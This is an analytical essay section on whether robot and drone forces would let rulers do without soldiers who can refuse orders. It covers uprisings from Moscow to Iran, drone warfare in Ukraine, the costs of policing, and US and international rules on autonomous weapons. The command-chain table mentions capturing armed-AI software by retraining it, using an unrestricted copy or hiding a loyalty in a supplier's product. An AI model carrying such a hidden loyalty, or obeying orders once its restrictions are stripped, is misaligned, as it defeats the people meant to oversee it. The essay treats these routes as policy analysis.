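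Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, fell in October 2000 after he refused to accept that he had lost an election. Hundreds of thousands of people came to Belgrade to protest, and most of the police did not shoot. Zoran Đinđić, one of the opposition's leaders, had met the commander of a feared special operations unit the night before and got him to promise not to intervene.

In January 2011, protests overwhelmed the police of Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. According to Svolik, the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled. Some later accounts doubt that Ammar ever received an order to shoot. Either way, the army, which was small and had few privileges to lose, did not save the president.

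In October 2025, after weeks of protest in Madagascar over water and power cuts, an army unit called CAPSAT joined the crowds. The same unit had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009. He fled the country, and within a week the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, was president.

People who rely on soldiers to refuse may therefore exchange one armed ruler for another. Sean Paul Ashley, writing in the *Journal of Peace Research*, studied nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013 and found that coups and civil wars were more likely afterwards if security forces had defected. The new governments also tended to be less democratic. In Serbia, members of the unit that had stood aside murdered Prime Minister Đinđić in 2003. Soldiers who can refuse a dictator's orders can also refuse those of a democratic government, so counting only the times when refusal helped protesters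 would be one-sided.

### Uprisings in which enough of them obeyed

In May 1989 the Chinese government ordered troops into Beijing to end the protests in Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men there. Other troops went in, but crowds blocked the streets and the troops withdrew. Xu's refusal did not change the result. The government replaced him, brought in units from several parts of the country, and tried again on the night of 3 June. This time soldiers, including the 38th, shot their way to the square and killed at least several hundred people. A court martial sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

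A ruler doesn't need every soldier to obey. Suppose he has ten regiments, each with an even chance of obeying and each deciding for itself. If he needs three regiments to retake one square, he has about a 95 per cent chance that enough will obey. If the whole country is in revolt and he needs eight, his chance falls to about 5 per cent. Real regiments watch one another, so widespread obedience and widespread refusal are both more likely than this example suggests. But the example may help to explain why a single general couldn't stop a very large army from clearing one city, while a small army's inaction was decisive in Tunisia.

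Bashar al-Assad of Syria kept the core of his forces for more than thirteen years after protests began in 2011. Many soldiers deserted, but his family had long favoured Alawis, members of its own religious minority, for important security posts. Svolik wrote early in the war that Alawi officers might fight "tooth and nail" because they feared that all Alawis would fall with the regime. Russia and Iran also helped keep Assad in power. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, much of his badly paid army stopped fighting. He announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but fled a few days later.

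Iran's security forces obeyed orders in January 2026, when protests that had begun over the collapse of the currency spread across the country. The forces, including the Revolutionary Guards, shot protesters in many cities. The Guards are separate from the regular army and have large business interests. The government put the death toll at more than 3,000, and human rights groups put it much higher. No large unit changed sides, and the protests subsided.

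### What machines would take away

In Moscow and Belgrade, machines that obeyed the government might well have reversed the outcome, so replacing soldiers with robots would remove a real protection. But in Beijing and Iran that protection failed, and robots could hardly have served the rulers better than their soldiers did.

Refusal seems to be an unreliable protection, and it matters most when an uprising is large and widespread. Machines could weaken it long before they replaced every soldier. If six of the ten regiments in the example were machines that always obeyed, a ruler who needed eight would need only two of the four human regiments to obey. The chance of getting all eight would rise from about 5 per cent to about 69 per cent.

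Even rulers whose soldiers always obey have to share something with them. In Syria, the Assad family gave Alawis, roughly a tenth of the population, a privileged place in the state. Iraq's rulers recruited heavily from their home town of Tikrit, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya put relatives in the most sensitive posts. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government can't safely do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from. A ruler guarded by machines would not need to favour any ethnic group, pay for loyalty or let generals run businesses. He would also have no reason to fear his guards, unless their designers had built them to refuse unlawful orders. The people who now benefit from a dictatorship could then be excluded along with everyone else.

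Some soldiers would probably foresee that robots could replace them. Svolik observes that soldiers who have gained a privileged position try to keep it. Generals might therefore resist buying robots that would make them unnecessary, which would delay automation. The army would have less reason to object to machines that watched or controlled civilians without threatening its own privileges.

Rich people who hire private guards also depend on those guards' obedience. In his 2018 essay *Survival of the Richest*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff described a meeting with five very rich men about how to survive a collapse of society. One of them, the head of a brokerage firm, had almost finished building an underground bunker and asked how he could keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men considered locking up the food with combinations that only they knew, making the guards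 wear disciplinary collars, or using robots as guards if somebody could build them in time. Rushkoff advised them to start treating their guards very well right away.

This is one writer's account of a private conversation, and it reveals little about what rich people in general plan. But it shows how much an owner's authority over armed employees depends on a working state. An owner can secure obedience with wages and contracts only while people accept the money and courts enforce the contracts. If the owner locked up the food, the guards would be hungry and armed, and they would have a strong reason to force the combination out of their employer. Of the ideas listed, only robots removed the guards' motive to rebel.

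In *Patchwork*, a series of blog posts from 2008, the programmer and political writer Curtis Yarvin proposed a technical way to prevent mutiny. He imagined small states run as companies to benefit their shareholders. Cryptographic locks would control the army's weapons, and the shareholders would have final authority over the codes, so if soldiers mutinied, their weapons would stop working. The idea has a precedent in nuclear weapons, which the United States began fitting with coded locks in the 1960s.

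Such a lock would protect a ruler from a coup much better than from refusal, because it could stop a rebel's gun from firing but couldn't make a loyal soldier fire on a crowd. If Dahl and colleagues are right that unarmed protests mostly lead soldiers to shirk or withdraw support, Yarvin's locks would have done nothing for the plotters in Moscow, whose men would not attack. An autonomous weapon would remove both risks, as long as it did what the ruler intended.

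### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most useful evidence would show when soldiers refused orders. If they usually did so while the ruler still seemed likely to win, their refusal was probably a cause of his fall. If they mostly waited until he was losing, they were reacting to his fall rather than causing it, and replacing them with machines would change less than people fear. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that could help, though it ends before the recent uprisings in Iran and Madagascar.

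Researchers also need to count the orders that rulers never gave because they expected soldiers to refuse. If a president makes concessions because he doubts that his troops would shoot, there may be no refusal to record. Minutes and memoirs from fallen regimes sometimes reveal such doubts. If these cases are common, statistics on mutinies underestimate how much protection people get from soldiers' ability to refuse. Greitens notes that research tends to look at protests that have already started, so it misses the ones that security services prevented. Including those would make the protection look weaker.

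The most direct test of whether refusal restrains rulers will come when governments use armed drones or robots against large crowds at home. Researchers could then compare uprisings of similar size in countries where a few operators controlled much of the force and countries where thousands of soldiers had to act. If refusal is a real check, governments that relied on a few operators should concede less and fall less often. If rulers can nearly always find enough people willing to shoot, the two kinds of government should fare about the same.

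## Can machines control a hostile population?

Machines that never refuse orders may still be unable to carry them out. To rule without the population's help, an elite would need machines that could win battles, guard the mines and power stations it depends on, and control people who resist in their own streets and homes. Armies have learned a great deal about machines in battle since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They know much less about robot guards, and even less about robot police, because no government has yet tried to control a hostile country mainly with robots.

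### Machines in battle

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, though the exact share is unknown. Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) cites Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, who put their share of Russian casualties at 70 to 80 per cent in May. Smith estimated around 96 per cent the same month. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports 302,000 Russian casualties from drones by late October, or about 30,000 a month. Ukraine's General Staff estimated total Russian losses at 46,230 in September, the worst month of the year until then. If both counts are right, drones account for around two-thirds of Russian losses or more. But these are Ukrainian claims about Russian losses, and outsiders can't verify them.

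Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, reported making about 151,500 attack flights in October and hitting 64,807 targets, including 16,796 soldiers, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). That is more than two attack flights for every target hit and about nine for every soldier, though many of the flights went after vehicles and equipment. The force also flew 104,000 reconnaissance missions. Its commander claimed that it killed or wounded 20,002 soldiers in November, according to UNN's *The Unmanned Systems Forces eliminated more than 50,000 occupiers during the autumn* (2026).

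Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies. They completed 31,398 missions in October, more than four times as many as in January, and the vast majority were supply runs (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Bidochko (2026) found in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in one brigade with a battalion of ground robots, about 95 per cent of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat.

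Robots have fought too. In April President Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. In July a Ukrainian unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun on a Russian-held shore, where it opened fire. The largest test came this autumn in Operation Vivaldi, near the town of Lyman, where Ukraine says it retook 277 square kilometres. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes robots there clearing mines, jamming signals, firing grenades and blowing themselves up inside Russian defences. They worked alongside infantry, and Ryan is clear that they did not replace it.

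Russian sources say that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against positions near Lyman in late October and that Russian drones destroyed them, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). Ukraine had not confirmed this by early November.

Ground robots don't last long at the front. In Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026), a commander says that robots near Kupiansk now survive three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. If robots lasted four missions everywhere, missions at October's pace would use up about 94,000 robots a year, while Ukraine's target for 2026 is 50,000. Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* (2026), an Israeli news report, says that Ukrainian defence officials think machines might eventually replace up to a third of the infantry, and that most front-line supply work alone would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year. Russia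 also loses many robots, but the figures conflict. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) notes that the General Staff's own total since 2022 is only 3,213.

People still drive most of these robots by remote control. Jamming, hills and bad weather can break a radio link, while a fibre-optic cable resists jamming but limits the robot's range and can snap, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*. An assault also needs someone to fly a drone overhead, because a robot's own camera sits too low to show much of the ground. Flying drones can do more on their own. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes drone software, told Smith that a soldier can now mark an area on a phone and let the drone fly there, find its targets and bomb them. Azhnyuk was promoting his own product, and his claim covers only a single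 drone on a single mission. Smith wrote in May that AI does not yet direct large numbers of drones together, and that holding territory still takes people, who spend months hiding in dugouts.

All this evidence comes from fighting a large army that has jammers, air defences and millions of drones. Rebels with rifles would be much easier opponents, so a robot army would probably have less trouble at home than the losses near Kupiansk suggest. But a city would be harder in one respect, because most of the people in view are civilians, whereas almost everyone on the far side of a front line is an enemy. Lindsay's doubts about automating war therefore apply more to cities.

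### Guarding a site

A guard robot has an easier job than an infantry robot because its owner can prepare the ground by paving paths, laying cables that nobody can jam, and installing cameras and charging points. Ukrainian soldiers recently did some preparation for a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). They scanned the route with a laser and gave the robot a three-dimensional model of it. A patrol around a power station, which follows the same route every night, would suit such a robot much better than an attack across unfamiliar fields.

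Most guard robots sold today only watch and call for help. New York's police leased one for the Times Square subway station in 2023. It couldn't climb stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the city ended the trial after a few months.

Armed guard systems also exist, and one failed badly when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel had placed remote-controlled machine guns, cameras and sensors along its fence with Gaza so that a few soldiers in control rooms could watch a long border. Hamas used small commercial drones to drop explosives on some of the guns and on the communications towers that linked them to their operators. Its fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places. The soldiers had plenty of firepower, but they relied on a few links that cheap drones could cut. Guns that could fire by themselves would not have needed those links, but they would also have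 shot at anyone who came too close.

A site is also harder to guard if it depends on supplies from outside. A square factory one kilometre wide has a fence four kilometres long. If its electricity comes through a 200-kilometre power line, guarding the line as closely as the fence would take 50 times as many robots, and saboteurs can choose where to cut it. A mine with its own power plant, airstrip and repair shop would be far safer. An elite that planned to live behind robot guards would therefore want compact places that, unlike an ordinary city, could run for a long time without deliveries.

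### Controlling people

AI has made the most progress in finding people. Sania and colleagues compared six systems for surveillance, policing and military targeting, including Moscow's facial recognition network and the platform that police in Xinjiang, in western China, use to flag people for investigation. They found that systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that help authoritarian rule. One was that the people assigned to check a system's output did not follow the rules, so human oversight had no effect. Officials who could refuse to target someone are therefore no protection if they approve every name on a list.

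When surveillance software produces a list of suspects, police still have to follow it up. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 police and security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year from August 2016, while it was building its surveillance system. That was roughly four new jobs for every 1,000 of its about 24 million people. The government also sent officials to stay in families' homes. Cameras and software may well have let it watch more people than earlier police states could, but in those years it used them together with a larger security force. Better software may later need fewer people to check its results, but someone would still have to visit suspects in person.

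Robots can do little of what police officers do. In 2016, after a gunman shot five officers dead in Dallas, police killed him by driving a bomb-disposal robot up to him with an explosive on its arm. Machines can find people and kill them, but most policing falls between the two, such as searching a flat, questioning a witness or pulling one man out of a crowd without hurting the others. A ruler who had only cameras and armed drones would have to ignore an offence or kill someone for it. Threats can fill part of this gap. People who know that a camera will recognise them may stay at home, and a government that controls bank accounts and travel passes can punish them without sending anyone, though such threats work best on people who still have something to lose.

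### Policing ten million people

Planners often estimate that they need 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, a rule of thumb from Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). By that rule, a country of ten million needs 200,000. McGrath's *Troop Density*, an analysis of seven past military operations, shows that the number rests on some questionable assumptions. The rule was also meant for operations whose aim, in Quinlivan's words, is "not to destroy an enemy but to provide security for residents" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Force Size and Stability Operations*, 2006). An elite that didn't care whether residents were safe could leave whole districts unpoliced, but one that wanted to control them by fear might need more people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that foreign forces relying on coercion needed more troops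 than those trying to win people over, and that protecting or coercing a population takes more troops than going after the rebels.

The table below starts from Quinlivan's 200,000 people and replaces some of them with robots. The costs are invented. Each person costs $40,000 a year. Each automated post needs two robots, so that one can work while the other charges or is repaired. A robot costs $20,000, lasts two years, and needs $5,000 of power and parts a year.

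| Assumption | People needed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | 200,000 | $8.0 billion |
| Machines fill 150,000 posts, one person runs each machine | 350,000 | $18.5 billion |
| Machines fill 150,000 posts, one person runs 10 machines | 80,000 | $7.7 billion |
| Machines fill 150,000 posts, one person runs 100 machines | 53,000 | $6.6 billion |
| Machines fill 190,000 posts, one person runs 100 machines | 13,800 | $6.3 billion |
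| The same, but each machine lasts only two months | 13,800 | $48.1 billion |

With an operator for every machine, the ruler would need more people than before and would pay more than twice as much. Ukraine accepts this kind of trade-off because its robots keep soldiers out of danger, but a ruler afraid of mutiny would gain nothing from it. Once each person can run ten machines, the number of people needed falls sharply. After that, the number of posts that machines can't fill matters more than further improvements in autonomy. Going from 10 machines per person to 100 reduces the number of people needed by 27,000, while automating another 40,000 posts reduces it by about 39,000.

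A force of 13,800 is about the size of one army division, small enough for the ruler to hand-pick. The main advantage for him would be that far fewer people could refuse his orders. He would save very little money, and on these assumptions the last version is cheaper than a human force only if the machines last longer than about 16 months.

If people kept wrecking the machines, replacing them could be very expensive, but perhaps still affordable for a rich elite. Suppose the country's income is $500 billion a year. Spending $48 billion would take nearly 10 per cent of it, well below the 24 per cent that the elite in the first example from Acemoglu and Robinson's model would pay for repression that was sure to work. At the loss rates near Kupiansk, though, a $20,000 robot that made one trip a day would cost about $1.8 million a year to keep replacing. For 380,000 robots, that comes to about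 $680 billion a year, more than the country's entire income. Whether the elite could afford the force therefore depends on how well the population could fight back, which a rule based only on the number of inhabitants leaves out.

In 83 cases analysed by the Dupuy Institute, which collects data on past wars, results closely followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents. Governments with more than ten times as many forces nearly always won. If one person in 2,000 took up arms in a country of ten million, there would be 5,000 rebels, and 50,000 troops or their equivalent would probably be enough. If one in 200 did, the government would need 500,000. Machines that killed bystanders could lead more people to rebel, and the government would then need more machines.

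### How much work guarding already takes

Rulers and owners already pay for a lot of control. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call this guard labour, which Frase (2014), in *Guards, Workers, Machines*, sums up as "guarding stuff rather than making stuff". In an article that Econlib quotes, Bowles and Jayadev say that roughly one in four American workers does guard labour and that this share has risen fourfold since 1890, though a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, puts the rise at fivefold. Sweden's share is less than half of America's. Using their own definition, Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found that guard labour rose from 19.5 per cent of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017.

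These numbers are so large because they include people who impose discipline at work, such as supervisors. Counting only guards, police, the armed forces and people who make weapons gives a far smaller total, about 5.2 million Americans in 2011, according to Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people*. Quartz notes that some of the narrower counts also include firefighters and animal-control officers. The 5.2 million is about 17 for every 1,000 inhabitants, close to Quinlivan's rule, though the count includes soldiers stationed abroad.

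Bowles and Jayadev also found that more unequal places tend to have more guards. This doesn't prove that inequality causes the guarding, since crime or history could explain part of both. If it does, a society split between a few owners and everyone else would need more guarding than any present society, because it would be more unequal. But in an economy without workers, the largest part of guard labour, supervision, would disappear even without guard robots. The remaining work would be protecting property and the owners themselves, which guard robots are designed to do.

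### Mines without people

Control can also fail without a battle. Clerks can lose files, engineers can let machines break, and shopkeepers can forget what they saw. This is one commenter's main objection to rule by robots in the discussion under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*. He argues that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate. A conqueror who fails at this can draw hardly any power from a modern economy, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people. He thinks the same applies to a government facing its own people, because a large enough protest forces it to fight as an occupier at home. He guesses that a government has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of losing such a fight. At 10 per cent, a regime that had to win one every decade would have about a one-in-three chance of falling within 40 years.

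Another participant replies that this is only true while rulers need people. If machines do the work, a ruler needs mines and other resources for building more machines, and he can ignore what the population thinks as long as his robots hold them. The first commenter counters that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population living around it, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel them all. A third participant calls this willingness a "crux parameter", meaning that much of the disagreement depends on it.

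How much pressure rebels can put on a government depends partly on whether they can reach its source of income. During most of Angola's civil war (1975–2002), rebels controlled large parts of the countryside, but the government lived on oil, much of it from platforms at sea that the rebels couldn't reach, so it could lose territory and people without losing its income. In Nigeria, much of the oil came through pipelines in the swamps of the Niger Delta. Militants blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers until the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments in 2009. A few thousand fighters could not have overthrown the state, but they could make protecting the oil more expensive than giving them a share of the revenue.

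The first commenter similarly argues that in war generally, an attacker usually does better by making a deal if the defenders can destroy what it wants. People whose labour was worthless could therefore keep some leverage as saboteurs, as long as they lived near something valuable and fragile. Automation would not necessarily end this, since an automated mine is as easy to blow up as any other and might depend on more cables. But most people do not live beside a mine, and a ruler with a secure site at sea or in the desert could ignore resistance in the rest of the country.

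Some rulers have killed or expelled people on a large scale without robots. In 2017 Myanmar's army used human soldiers to drive more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh within a few months. But in an ordinary economy even a cruel ruler has a reason to stop, because mass expulsion destroys the workforce, whereas an owner who needed only the land would have no such reason.

The objection from legitimacy is therefore strong while an economy still needs the people in it, but it weakens as that need disappears, so it does least to rule out the full split. Even then, another commenter expects a very small ruling group to hear only flattery, lose the experts who maintain its systems, and quarrel over succession. Those are reasons to doubt that such a regime would last, though even a few decades of it would do serious harm to the people it excluded.

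### Whom cheap drones favour

Drone prices seem to favor rebels. A drone that can kill a soldier costs about $500, according to Azhnyuk, and in October Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported a rate of 2.3 flights for each target hit. If every flight used up a drone, a hit would cost about $1,200, compared with $20,000 for the guard robot in the earlier example. Rebels would do much worse than a professional force that makes 104,000 reconnaissance flights a month, but they could miss 30 times for each hit and still spend less than the robot's owner.

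After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups with no air force adapted commercial and farm drones to drop home-made bombs. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of these drones in an offensive that captured many army posts and several towns near the Chinese border. The army's soldiers had little protection against air attack and had not expected to need it.

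The rebels' advantage did not last. The army bought its own drones and jammers, many of them from China, and China made it harder for the rebels to get supplies. In 2025 the army recovered some of the towns. Conscription, air strikes and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped it, so drones explain only part of the change. But both sides depended on the same foreign factories, and the government was in a better position to buy from them.

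Rebels in general would have trouble getting drone parts. Smith reports that China makes nearly all the batteries and electric motors that drones use. A population shut out of the economy would have little money for imports and perhaps no port to bring them through. It would have to rely on smuggling, scrap, or a foreign government that wanted to hurt its rulers. The rulers might have trouble too, if they had no drone factories and China disliked them.

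Countermeasures against drones could help either side. Azhnyuk told Smith about a laser that takes about three seconds to bring down a drone and costs roughly $3 million, the price of 6,000 small drones. He doubts it could stop even 600 arriving together. A ruler might still buy a few for his palace, because rebels would find it hard to gather 600 drones and launch them at once unnoticed. Lasers would be far too expensive to install along a power line, so countermeasures of this kind protect the rulers better than the economy.

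Rebels also need skilled drone pilots, and in Ukraine both armies hunt such pilots. Michael Kofman, a military analyst quoted in Asia Times's 2025 reprint of Smith's essay, reported that Ukrainian losses had shifted from infantry towards drone crews and supply troops. He also reported that fog, wind and rain badly reduce what drones can do. A resistance movement may have only a few dozen good pilots, and a government that tracks phones and radio signals could find them. Autonomous drones would make pilots less important, which might help rebels more than rulers because untrained people could use the drones. But rebels would need to obtain the software, and its makers might limit where it works.

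In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues compared the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and they doubt that drones consistently favour anyone. They describe a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defence and jamming, work well only with support from other forces, and most benefit the side with better training and organisation. Their cases came before the mass use of very cheap drones in Ukraine, which may have changed the balance, but later events fit their argument fairly well. In late 2021 imported drones helped Ethiopia's government drive back rebels advancing on the capital, and two years later drones were helping rebels in Myanmar.

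Drones may instead favour whoever is trying to prevent control. A few people with explosives could already wreck a pipeline, and drones let them do it from several kilometres away. This makes anything spread out over a hostile country more expensive for an elite to run. But drones don't give the majority a way to win back the country, because they can't run a city for rebels any better than for a ruler. Smith's forecast about the power of numbers could therefore come true for crowds but not for saboteurs.

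### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful measure would be the number of people a government employs to control every 1,000 inhabitants it rules against their will. If machines can replace an occupation force, that number should fall where many machines are used, without a rise in sabotage or a collapse in economic output. Researchers could study the parts of Ukraine under Russian control once they can work there, because large numbers of drones and cameras are already in use and many residents did not choose their rulers. A low number would not prove much if most of the hostile residents had already left, so researchers would also have to count those who left.

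Loss rates among guard and police robots would help estimate the cost of controlling a population with machines. The figures from Ukraine come from a war between armies, and nobody has published comparable ones for robots attacked by local residents with hammers, paint and the occasional home-made bomb. Security companies probably have some of these data and could publish them.

A mine or power station that ran for years in hostile territory, with no local staff and no deal with the people nearby, would be strong evidence for the reply to the legitimacy objection. If owners with excellent robots still paid the local population, that would suggest sabotage still worked. China's export restrictions come close to an experiment on the effects of cheap drones, because they changed rebels' supplies for reasons that often had little to do with a particular war. Researchers could compare how rebels'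 territorial gains changed after the restrictions in countries where the rebels relied on Chinese parts and in countries where they had another source.

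## Who would command armed machines, and under what rules?

A government can decide by law whose orders an armed robot accepts, but not how well it sees in fog or how long it survives near a front line. Command is therefore probably the part of the scenario most open to choice, and it is easier to settle early. An army with a few hundred armed robots can change their command rules with a memo, but if robots had already replaced most of its soldiers, it would need the consent of whoever the robots obeyed.

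### How an order reaches a machine

In the United States, an order to use military force normally passes from the president to the defence secretary, then to a senior commander, then through other officers to the person operating the weapon. An armed robot adds to this chain the software, which has to carry out the order, and its supplier, usually a private company, which decided in advance what the software would refuse.

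| Link | How it can block an order | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| President and defence secretary | Decline to give it | Win the office or seize it |
| Senior officers | Refuse, delay or ask for legal advice | Replace them with loyalists |
| Operator | Decline to launch, or switch the machine off | Hand-pick the operators, or need fewer of them |
| Software | Refuse certain kinds of order | Retrain it, or use a copy without the restrictions |
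| Supplier | Build in limits, or refuse to sell | Threaten or replace the company, or hide a loyalty in its product |

A handful of operators could run a thousand drones, so an order to attack a crowd would need far fewer people's cooperation than it does with infantry. Software that blocked such an order could make up for many of the soldiers who might have refused it. But engineers who can make drones block a president's unlawful order could also make them block a lawful one, and each additional person given a veto could abuse it.

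Human operators may soon have less control over strikes. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new targeting doctrine for American forces. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes a change from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An operator who only monitors can't prevent a strike by withholding approval and has to intervene in time to stop it. If one person watched 100 drones and each proposed a strike every ten minutes, they would have six seconds to judge each proposal. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may well be true now, since the doctrine describes future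 systems.

### Rules about autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before deployment. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles.

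The department can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told it to do so within 90 days in NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a new public version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A weapon that falls outside the definition escapes the reviews.

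An act of Congress would be harder to rewrite. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but this is only an early step towards a law.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the general law of war still applies to them, so whoever uses them must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For more than a decade, governments have discussed adding specific rules to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block new rules.

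The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Despite its reliance on drones, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports. Early on 21 November, they agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

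Even a binding protocol might do little for people threatened by their own government. The convention covers wars between states and, for countries that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but not riots or other internal disturbances. Similarly, the ban on chemical weapons forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. A government could therefore give up autonomous weapons in war and still let its police have them. The Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans would help indirectly, because a ruler whose army had no such weapons would have to build them for use at home.

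### Rules about force at home

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Congress allows it in the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to put down a rebellion or to enforce federal law where he considers the ordinary means unworkable. The president largely judges for himself whether the situation qualifies. The 1878 law does not cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

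Neither law depends on whether soldiers or machines carry out the order. But prosecutors have hardly ever used the 1878 law, so its effect has depended on officers and their lawyers respecting it. Courts can be slow, which matters much less when soldiers can refuse orders in the meantime. In June 2025 President Trump sent National Guard troops and marines to Los Angeles without invoking the Insurrection Act. A federal judge ruled in September that the deployment had broken the 1878 law, but most of the troops had already left, and the government appealed.

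Different rules apply to police. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officers may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no serious danger, and the same limit should apply to an officer who kills with a robot. There seems to be no federal law on armed police robots, so states and cities have set their own rules. North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones but not tear gas or stun guns. California requires police to get approval from elected local officials for military equipment, including robots. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with robots as a last resort, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

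Internal policies are the easiest rules to lift. The Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, bars improper mass surveillance with AI. But a revision that took effect in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that no independent office has to review waivers, that the department need not tell Congress about them, and that they do not expire. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* adds that waivers must be consistent with the law, and that the department still bars arrests and searches based solely on an AI system's output. The chief AI officer could presumably waive that rule too, where no law requires it.

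International human rights law covers a state's treatment of its own people, and UN principles adopted in 1990 allow police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A powerful government that ignores these rules risks little more than criticism. The rules about force at home mostly assume that humans will carry it out, and the rules that mention autonomous weapons are mostly about war.

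### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law sets no limit, a supplier's contract may contain the only written one. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

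Anthropic considered both uses unsafe. The Pentagon replied that it must be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor decide how it operates, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The two sides disagreed about whether the law was enough of a limit, and the law permits a great deal. American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, for example, and Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

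The talks failed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the military was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran.

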